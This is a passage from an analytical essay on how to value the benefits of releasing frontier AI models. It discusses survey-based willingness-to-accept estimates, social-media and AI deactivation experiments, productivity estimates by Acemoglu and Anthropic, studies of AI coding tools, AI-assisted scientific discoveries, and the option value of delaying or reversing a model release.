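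The researchers tested the idea on American college students in the summer of 2023, with 371 users of TikTok and 235 of Instagram. They first measured how much they would have to pay each student to deactivate her account for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they said that a computer would draw an offer and that they would invite one randomly selected student at each university to take part. If the offer was higher than the student's minimum, she would receive the full offer, so overstating her minimum couldn't raise her payment but could make her lose an offer she would have accepted.

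The researchers then described a large-scale deactivation that they would carry out if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. Each student said how much she would want to be paid to quit if the researchers had also asked all the other participants to quit for money. Finally, she chose between keeping things as they were and having every participant's account deactivated, including her own. Further choices established how much she would pay for the outcome she preferred, or would need as compensation for the other one.

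| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when other participants have also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average value of having all participants quit | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay to have all participants quit | 60% | 46% |

The usual method would therefore credit TikTok with a benefit of $55 per user, even though the average user would have paid $24 to be rid of it. In the model, the $79 difference is the cost of being the one person left out. Users who wanted to live without a platform most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. People who didn't use the platforms disliked them even more, and would have paid an average of $65 for the students to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram.

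The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps to check whether students just enjoy the idea of switching off a technology company's product. Students valued the apps' existence less than their own access, but the value they put on existence was still large and positive. The negative result seems to come from something specific to social media.

The average figures are less certain than the existence of the trap. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined probably liked the platforms more. When asked hypothetically, 57% of the Instagram users who were willing to take part preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who weren't. The median Instagram user in the experiment valued the platform's existence at $10, even though the average was negative. The large-scale deactivation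 never happened, because the researchers didn't recruit enough students at any university, but participants had put the chance of reaching the target at about 45%, so they took the possibility seriously.

Bursztyn and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025. A 2023 draft also reported answers to hypothetical questions about other products. Of the people who had bought luxury brands for themselves, 44% would have preferred a world without those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. These answers had no consequences for the respondents, but the iPhone result suggests that a trap can involve the pace of new versions as well as the product itself.

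A person can also overvalue a product for reasons unrelated to other people. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and compared them with a randomly chosen control group. Those who quit spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being. Afterwards, they used Facebook less than the control group and put a lower value on it.

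According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the median user in that experiment had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. If a month without Facebook lowers the price people ask, some of the original price probably reflected habit or a mistaken idea of life without it. The same might be true of someone who says in a survey that she wouldn't give up ChatGPT for $200.

### Are chatbots more like TikTok or like Google Maps?

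For many uses, a chatbot is closer to a map. In the March 2026 survey, 84% of users sought information with AI, 55% wanted practical guidance and 54% used it for writing. The man with the hospital letter gains just as much whether or not his neighbours have a chatbot, and he wouldn't be embarrassed to be the only one on his street without one. For uses like his, willingness to accept is a reasonable measure of the benefit, apart from the problems with imaginary money.

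The survey method can overstate a chatbot's benefit when people use it to compete with each other. Suppose that 100 people apply for one job, and that a chatbot can improve anybody's covering letter. Each applicant might want $30 to write without it while the other 99 keep it, or $3,000 in total. If all 100 lost it, somebody would still get the job, and each applicant might lose only the time it saves, worth perhaps $5. The survey method would count $3,000 of benefit, but the applicants as a group would gain only $500. The method may also overstate the benefit to students writing essays for a class graded on a curve, or to freelancers bidding for the same contract.

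Nobody knows how much of the $172 billion comes from uses like these. Almost half of respondents used AI for their jobs, and those who did valued it more. But much work isn't a contest, and an employee who finishes a report sooner has created a real benefit. A trap that affected only part of the value would reduce the total without making it negative.

Chatbots can also raise people's willingness to accept by making the alternatives worse. Ten years ago, a programmer could ask her question on a busy internet forum. If most of the forum's members now ask a chatbot instead, she may wait days for an answer there, so she will want more money to give up her own chatbot. The survey would record her higher price as an increase in the benefit of AI, although part of the increase comes from the loss of the forum.

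As in the example of the three developers, the trap matters most in an assessment of frontier models as a group, because the job applicants would have chatbots even if one developer didn't release another model. A new model could still make matters slightly worse if it wrote better letters and all 100 applicants felt they had to pay for it.

### What happens when people lose their AI tools

The closest AI equivalent of the Facebook experiment is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a control group, a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people were using their ChatGPT accounts on other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection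 made up only about 3% of conversation topics.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. The effect was small but lasted, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. The 14-day group also met more people in person and reported more social support. Some participants said they had asked a relative for a recipe or thought through a problem with a colleague instead of using AI. The group's emotional state, broader psychological well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

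A user who is asked how much she would have to be paid to give up AI probably doesn't subtract the value of the conversations she would have had with other people. If so, she slightly overstates her own benefit. A relative she would have asked for a recipe may also lose out, since he misses the conversation too and might have enjoyed it more than she did. That loss grows as more people use AI, so chatbots could resemble social media in this way even when people use them alone.

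The results need some caution. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, roughly $170 a month, so the sample excludes the users who account for so much of the $172 billion. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, although the researchers adjusted for this. Nearly a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group had used AI when they weren't supposed to. Participants also knew the study was about giving up AI, so they may have been more likely to notice or report the conversations they expected to interest the researchers.

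The experiment also can't show whether users are in a trap, because everyone around the participants kept their AI tools. Zhao and colleagues report no prices from before and after the two weeks, so we don't know whether going without ChatGPT lowers the value people put on it, as going without Facebook did. Participants said they used AI less two weeks later, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference from the control group.

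A better test would combine these designs. Researchers could ask students at one college how much they would have to be paid to give up AI on their own, and how much they would pay, or have to be paid, for the whole college to give it up for a month. They could then carry out the deactivation and repeat the questions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for AI, and recruiting enough students would be hard, as it was for TikTok. For now, an assessor could at least ask users what they do with AI as well as how much they would accept to give it up, and count the value of the hospital letter in full while discounting that of the covering letter.

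## How much do they add to production and research?

The consumer survey leaves out most of what companies and their customers gain from AI. If a chatbot helps a company write its payroll program in three weeks instead of five, the company saves wages and may lower its prices. Economists estimate this kind of benefit by asking how much more an economy could make with the same workers and equipment. They call this measure of efficiency total factor productivity (TFP).

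### From hours saved to national output

The usual starting point is Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the percentage cost saving multiplied by the task's share of all costs. If payroll work makes up 1% of costs and becomes 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI in a paper that he first circulated in 2024. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as a product of four numbers:

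TFP gain ≈ task scope × feasibility × labour share × gain per task

Task scope is the share of work, weighted by wages, that AI could help with, and Acemoglu used 19.9%. Feasibility is the part of that work for which AI would pay for itself within ten years, which he put at 23%. For the gain per task he averaged the results of two experiments, one on writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%), and got a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour accounts for only about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the total is

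0.199 × 0.23 × 0.535 × 0.27 = 0.0066

This is a gain of 0.66% over the whole ten years. In an economy the size of America's, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year, it would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of that period. Acemoglu considers 0.66% an upper limit, because both experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks brings his estimate below 0.53%.

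*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses the same theorem and gets a much larger number. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI reduced the time by about 80%. Anthropic then weighted the tasks by wages. If the whole economy adopted current models within ten years, as Anthropic assumed, output per hour of work would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, and TFP by about 1.1.

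### Which input makes the difference?

Anthropic's estimated TFP gain over ten years is about 11%, or 17 times Acemoglu's. To see why, we can work backwards from Anthropic's measure of the gain per task, which is the logarithm of the ratio of time without AI to time with it. An 80% time saving is therefore a gain of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. To produce 1.8% extra growth a year for ten years, tasks with that gain would have to make up about 11% of all paid work.

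| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of paid work affected | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 |
| Gain per affected task | 0.27 | 1.61 | 6.0 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | about 11% | about 17 |

The gain per task matters most. Of the factor of 6, a factor of 3 is a real disagreement over whether the saving is 80% or 27%. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the logarithm, which is appropriate if each task's share of total costs stays the same as the task gets cheaper. But a business may need its tasks in fixed proportions. An estate agent who writes house descriptions five times faster still has to show people round the houses. In that case, saving 80% of the time on 11% of the work frees about 9% of all hours, and output per hour rises by about 10% over the decade instead of nearly 20%.

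The 80% figure is doubtful. Claude's estimates could not account for the time people spent checking or correcting its work after the conversation ended. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and one negative result, though some of them tested older models. Anthropic also compared Claude's estimates with the recorded completion times of 1,000 software tasks. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers had (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50), but it tended to overestimate how long they took. If it also overestimates how long the tasks in conversations would take without AI, it exaggerates the time saved.

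In January, Anthropic (2026) lowered its estimate of the extra growth in output per hour from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2, after accounting for how often Claude fails at different tasks. A quick answer that is wrong may save no time, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude fails more often at complex tasks, where the potential time savings are larger. The lower estimate still implies a TFP gain of 6% to 8% over the decade, about ten times Acemoglu's.

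A company that sells a model is also not the ideal judge of how much time the model saves, particularly when the model itself makes the estimate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says that the company had lacked visibility into what happens outside user sessions, and it began surveying users in April. For now, an assessor could defend any value of B from $200 billion a year to more than $2 trillion by the end of the decade. These figures cover only the United States, and they are for AI as a whole.

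### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

Growth accounting assumes that time saved on a task turns into output that somebody wants. Software is a good place to check this because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

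The researchers looked at three generations of coding tools. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types. The second edits files while the developer supervises, and the third works on its own and submits finished changes. The table shows the effect about six months after adoption, at successive stages from writing code to publishing a program.

| Stage | Autocomplete alone | All three generations |
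|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | about 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | +36% | +180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +10% | +30% |

Somebody who measured the benefit of AI by lines of code would therefore get an answer dozens of times larger than somebody who counted releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while the human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

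[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily a stage relies on the previous one, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. For a 228% increase in code (A = 3.28), the formula gives a 54% increase in the number of files changed, the stage between lines and commits. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives a 9% increase in releases, close to the 10% the researchers observed.

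According to the formula, releases would rise by only 9.4% even if code were free and unlimited, because people would still have to review and test everything. The researchers call their model highly stylised, and in reality developers would move some of their time from writing to reviewing. But the model explains why a tool that helps with the later stages, as the newer ones do, can be worth more than one that writes code faster.

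Released software benefits people only if they use it. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The number of new Android apps and Chrome extensions also rose without an increase in total downloads.

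Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have brought consumers little benefit. This seems right for app stores, but their data leave out software that businesses create for their own use, such as the payroll program or a stock tracker that a shopkeeper gets a chatbot to write. The researchers also couldn't measure quality directly. Downloads might have stayed flat partly because people have limited time to look for new apps, and good apps may need more than three months to attract users.

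### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of private business software that those data don't cover. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

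Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption and adjusted for company-wide changes in each month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at April 2026 levels of use. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so this estimate doesn't cleanly isolate AI's effect. Two stricter methods gave much smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant.

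The developers seem to have produced more. A target like this encourages cheating, most easily by splitting work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes made up a larger share of the total. Working extra days explains at most a fifth of the gain. However, He and colleagues say that their checks do not show what the added code is worth.

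Human review declined as output grew. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss security flaws that nobody has found yet. Such flaws belong in R in the justification test, and they could harm the company's customers.

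Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is small compared with a programmer's salary, but spending rose to 20 times its earlier level while the number of pull requests rose to 1.7 times its earlier level. The company set no limits on spending and had many new projects, where the gains were larger (44%, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older projects). The researchers therefore regard their results as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

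### Is the benefit late, or missing?

Defenders of AI respond to weak results by arguing that a new technology takes time to produce benefits. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. As He and colleagues explain, the computers of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only once companies had also reorganised their work and taught people new skills.

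*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this affects the statistics. Suppose a company normally produces $100 million of goods a year. One year, it asks some of its staff to redesign the business around a new technology, and output falls to $95 million. Measured productivity drops by 5%, although the company has built something valuable that its accounts don't show. A few years later, the same staff produce $108 million, and productivity seems to jump without a cause. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs, like a J. The economists estimated that American TFP was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017 once they counted hidden investments connected with computers and software.

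A useless technology would produce the same dip in productivity. A company that spends two years reorganising itself around a bad product has high costs and low output, and its managers can still say that gains are coming. The J-curve is a good explanation only if it makes a prediction that could turn out false. For example, its defenders could predict that companies that reorganise more will gain more, and give a date by which this should happen.

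The evidence from programming is mixed on whether AI helps people more as they learn to use it. At He and colleagues' company, the effect of AI grew from 1.51 times after three months to 1.99 times after nine, which fits that explanation. But Demirer and colleagues attribute a similar rise mainly to better models. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, they found that the effect fell and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model. Autocomplete users, whose model didn't change during the period studied, showed no such rise, though they would be expected to if experience were the main cause.

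An assessor should probably count delayed gains only when there is some sign of them, and should discount them for the wait. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit of $100 that arrives in five years is worth about $84 today. The total should also include the cost of reorganising.

### An enzyme and 722 manuscripts

Neither Acemoglu nor Anthropic includes faster scientific progress, which could matter more than everything they do include. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main objection. It suggests that even a fairly mild change, such as more fields of research relying on large amounts of computing, could double the growth rate of productivity. This is speculative, but we can examine discoveries from 2026.

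In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). The New York Times (2026) then asked, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Who deserves the credit is a different question from how much the model contributed to society. The group may deserve nearly all the credit even if Claude saved it a year of work. Equally, Claude could have made a discovery entirely alone and added almost nothing, if a laboratory was going to publish the same result a week later. For the justification test, we need the counterfactual benefit, the benefit that would not have arisen, or not as soon, without the model. For a discovery that somebody would have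 made anyway, this is roughly

value per year × number of years the model saved

Suppose an enzyme will be worth $10 million a year, and the model brought its discovery forward by six months. The model's contribution is then $5 million. Someone who credited the model with the whole discovery would count $200 million, using a discount rate of 5% a year. The Copenhagen group's four years of work suggest that the discovery was already close, though only people who know the research could estimate how close.

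In the second case, on 6 October, OpenAI (2026) published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for a special class of geometric objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors.

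A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is interesting. Manuscripts without a Lean proof take much more work to check. If there were 300 of them and each took an expert a month, checking them would take 25 years of expert time. Software reviewers face the same problem. A single manuscript that changes how people work in a field could be worth more than the other 721, so the total of 722 measures activity rather than value, as the number of commits does.

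These manuscripts are a benefit of building the model rather than releasing it, because OpenAI obtained them without a release and can publish them whether or not it ever releases the model. In an assessment of the release, they would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The release's contribution to mathematics would be the work that outsiders could do with the model and OpenAI would not do itself.

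### How much of the value does the developer keep?

If another scientist builds on one of these proofs, the benefit is a spillover, and OpenAI and its customers may gain nothing from it. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that they captured about 7% at first, and that competition then eroded their extra profits by about 20% a year. Nearly all the remaining value went to consumers, mostly through lower prices, so much of it was consumer surplus and not spillover.

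Dividing a developer's profit by this figure is not a reliable way to estimate total value. If a developer makes $1 billion more than a normal return on its investment, dividing by 0.022 gives a total value of about $45 billion. But 2.2% is an average over half a century of American business, and frontier AI could be far from the average in either direction. The method also fails for a developer that loses money, since it would turn a $1 billion loss into a $45 billion loss to society. It also leaves out safety, so a developer that saved money by dropping its safeguards would make more profit and appear more beneficial.

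### Counting the same hour twice

We now have several estimates of B, but it would be a mistake to add them up. Nearly half of the people in the consumer survey used AI for their jobs. Suppose one of them is an accountant, and a chatbot lets her do an extra $400 of work a month. Her employer keeps $300 and pays her the other $100 as a bonus. She also uses the chatbot to plan her holidays, which is worth $20 a month to her.

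She says she would need to be paid $120 to give up AI, and growth accounting records the $400 of extra work. These add up to $520, but the true benefit is $420 because both figures include her $100 bonus. If competition later forces her employer to pass its $300 on to clients through lower prices, the total is still $420. An assessor who also added the clients' savings would count that $300 twice.

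The simplest way to avoid counting benefits at work twice is to measure them from the production side and use the survey only for private uses. Researchers would have to ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI at home while keeping it at work. The published survey did not separate the two, and we can't halve its $172 billion estimate because people who used AI at work valued it more. Even then, some of the value to workers might not be monetary. If a chatbot spares a worker a tedious evening with a spreadsheet but her output stays the same, growth accounting would miss a benefit that the survey could capture.

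Gains in research can also be counted twice. Scientists' wages are part of the national wage bill, so a growth estimate may already include the hours that AI saves them. Before adding the value of a discovery that AI brought forward, an assessor should subtract the value of the hours saved in making it. Job losses should be assessed separately, since output per worker can rise while the number of workers falls.

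## How can benefits from uses nobody has foreseen be valued?

The consumer survey and the growth estimates cover things people already do, with or without AI. They leave out uses that nobody has invented yet. For some earlier technologies, uses invented later made up most of the value.

Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, working paper 1992, journal article 1995) sets out the standard theory. In this theory, many industries use the technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and each improvement makes it more worthwhile for those industries to invent things of their own.

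The electric motor is a good example because by itself it only turns a shaft. Many factory owners first used one to replace a steam engine and gained little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories then no longer needed belts running from a central engine and could arrange their machines in the order of the work. Other people used the motor to invent refrigerators and washing machines. Each new product gave motor makers a bigger market and a reason to improve their motors, which made further products possible.

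Most of the value therefore came from inventors who didn't make motors. The motor makers could not have listed these inventions in advance or charged for most of the benefit. But an assessor who counts the refrigerator's value as a benefit of the motor has to subtract the cost of developing the refrigerator.

Frontier models already have users in many industries, and they improve quickly. It is less clear whether they are leading to many valuable inventions elsewhere, since the extra apps in Demirer and colleagues' data attracted no extra downloads. An assessor could value such inventions at zero, extrapolate from past technologies, ask experts for scenarios, or use option value.

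### Counting unknown uses as zero

Valuing unforeseen uses at zero is almost certainly wrong. Someone who did this for the electric motor in 1890 would have missed nearly all of its benefit. However, a value of zero is easy to check and gives a developer no room to make benefits up.

Leaving out unforeseen uses understates B, so a model that passes the justification test without credit for them would also pass with some credit. A model that narrowly fails might deserve to pass. This reasoning works only if the assessor has dealt with unforeseen harms separately, because leaving those out makes the model look better than it is.

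### Extrapolating from past technologies

The average historical return on science includes benefits from uses that nobody foresaw when the research began. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. A similar average for general-purpose technologies would give an assessor a starting point for estimating AI's benefits.

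Past general-purpose technologies are a weak guide to a new one, though, because there are very few to average and they differ widely. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in *General Purpose Technologies*, compare electricity and information technology, which may be the two most important. They find that electrification spread more broadly, while information technology seems more revolutionary as a technology and came with a stronger slowdown in productivity.

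Hindsight is a bigger problem. We call electricity a general-purpose technology because we know how widely it came to be used. Suppose ten inventions once looked equally promising, and two eventually brought a benefit of 100 each while the other eight brought 2 each. Someone who studies only the two successes will expect 100 from the next promising invention, but the average of all ten is 21.6.

History also suggests that the benefits come late. Helpman and Trajtenberg's model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* produces a pattern like the J-curve with each new general-purpose technology.

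Economists discount late benefits, mainly because money invested today would grow and because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. The present value of a benefit is its future value divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. Electric motors took roughly 40 years to transform factories. At an assumed rate of 3.5%, a $100 benefit that far away is worth about $25 today, and at 1% about $67. The choice of rate can therefore matter as much as the forecast. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) argues that, under certain conditions, uncertainty about what future people will want has the same effect as a lower discount rate.

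### Asking experts for scenarios

The best-known optimistic scenario for AI comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

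Amodei argues that major discoveries such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, made about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that far more talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doubts that it could rise a hundredfold, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others. The outcomes he expects include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

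Amodei says his list has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. He also sets aside whether and when powerful AI will arrive, and describes a world in which everything goes right. An assessor would have to multiply the value of that world by its probability. If that world is worth 1,000, a probability of 5% adds 50 to B, and 0.5% adds 5. No one has a forecasting record good enough to show which probability is closer to the truth.

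Forecasts of harm have the same weakness. Clancy used forecasts from a tournament in which specialists debated the risks of new biological technology with superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term predictions. Even after the debates, the specialists' forecasts implied about 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters'.

Biologists have raised more specific objections to Amodei's essay. In an early reply, *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty argues that many bottlenecks in biology are physical, not computational. For example, copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Scientists also cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without testing it. AI could help them learn to predict this, but it would first need data from a great many slow experiments.

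Teslo points out in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a drug with a good chance of success can still take years to test. She is replying to a later remark by Amodei that trials of better-designed drugs might take only a year. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, and 83.7% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 patients, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

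Amodei has a partial answer. Even a drug that is very likely to work may have only a small effect, and he expects AI to produce drugs with much larger effects. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to prove it. Larger effects would therefore make an osteoporosis trial smaller and cheaper. They would shorten a trial of an anti-ageing drug much less, because researchers would still have to wait to see whether the patients live longer.

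The results so far are modest. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Amodei concedes that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval in the United States as of October 2026. Regulators are due to decide on one candidate, zasocitinib, early in 2027, but whether it counts as an AI discovery is disputed.

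This doesn't refute the scenario. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published this year, still places powerful AI a year or two away if current trends continue, and says that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. A drug designed in 2024 would not normally have reached patients by now, however good it was. There has been one major success at an earlier stage of research. In 2021 the AI company DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body, when about 50 years of laboratory work had produced only half of them. But as Transformer explains, DeepMind could train its system on a huge, clean collection of known protein shapes, and nothing comparable exists for cancer.

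Scenarios also can't fully account for unforeseen benefits. Curing cancer is one of the most widely foreseen uses of AI, so a scenario that includes it is little help in valuing uses that nobody has imagined.

### Option value

An assessor may not need a figure for unknown uses if the decision can wait or is reversible. Arrow and Fisher studied choices such as whether to build on wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. A government that may learn more about a valley's value has an extra reason to wait before building on it, because it can still build later but can't get the valley back once it has built.

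The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, the action is irreversible, and people can learn more by waiting.

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. Evidence then shows whether the model is good or harmful. There is a 0.8 chance that it is good, in which case its later use brings a benefit of 100, and a 0.2 chance that it is harmful, in which case its later use causes a harm of 300.

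| Decision | If the model is good | If the model is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 − 300 = −290 | 30 |
| Wait a year, then release only if it is good | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Release now, and withdraw it if it is harmful | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 | 90 |

Publishing the model's weights, which is irrevocable, has a positive expected value, so it passes the justification test against a baseline of never releasing the model. It is still a mistake, because waiting has an expected value 50 higher. Given the same unknown future, releasing the model now is the best choice if the developer offers it only as an online service, which can be withdrawn.

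To see where the difference comes from, let a be the first-year benefit, p the chance that the model is good, G the later benefit if it is good and H the later harm if it isn't:

- irrevocable release = a + pG − (1 − p)H
- waiting = pG
- release with withdrawal = a + pG

Waiting is better than irrevocable release when (1 − p)H is greater than a, which holds here because 60 is greater than 10. An assessor who forgot that new evidence would inform next year's decision would value waiting at only 80 − 60 = 20 and release the model now. Her value for waiting would be too low by 60, which is the quasi-option value.

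G does not appear in the comparison between waiting and irrevocable release, so the possibility of enormous unforeseen benefits is not by itself a reason to publish a model's weights today instead of next year. It becomes a reason if waiting delays all the later benefits by a year. At a discount rate of 3.5%, immediate release would then be better only if the later benefit in the example exceeded about 1,850, or six times the possible harm.

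Supporters of faster AI might say the benefit is that large. According to Transformer, more than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, so bringing a complete cure forward by a year could save nearly 10 million lives. But if Teslo is right, clinical trials will largely determine when a cure arrives, and releasing a model a year sooner might bring it forward by much less than a year. The computer scientist Emma Pierson, who has a roughly one in four chance of getting breast cancer because of a genetic mutation, has written that she would wait a little longer for a cure if this let people approach AI more carefully.

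### What the example assumes

The example assumes that a harmful model does negligible harm in its first year. If it did harm of x before the developer withdrew it, release with withdrawal would be worth 90 − 0.2x, which is less than the value of waiting if x is above 50. If the full harm of 300 came in the first week, being able to withdraw the model would be worthless. Withdrawal also can't erase what users have learned from a model or take back malicious software they have written with it.

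Somebody must also be willing to withdraw the model. By then it will have customers, many of whom would demand a lot of money to give it up. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He wants the US government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Without such a power, an assessor should hesitate to count an online service as fully reversible.

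The evidence in the example is conclusive, but real evidence rarely is. If the evidence identified only three quarters of harmful models, waiting would be worth 80 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 300 = 65, still more than twice the value of irrevocable release.

A more serious assumption is that the evidence arrives whether or not the developer releases the model. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning and explains that Arrow and Fisher derived their result for this case. If people could learn about the model only by using it, they would learn nothing from waiting a year. Waiting would then be worth at most 20, which is less than even irrevocable release.

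Frontier models fall somewhere in between. A developer can test many dangerous skills privately, but finding uses it didn't think of usually takes outsiders. A limited, reversible release may be a good compromise. If such a release brought only 2 in the first year but produced the same evidence, it would be worth 82, slightly more than waiting. But a thousand selected customers will probably discover fewer uses, good or bad, than a hundred million people would.

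### Unforeseen harms count too

An assessor who counts a model's unforeseen benefits also has to count its unforeseen harms, because both come from the same capabilities. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) accepts that one can weigh the chance of an unforeseen and very valuable discovery from a physics experiment against a small chance of disaster. But he notes that such a benefit could only justify the risk, not show that it was negligible.

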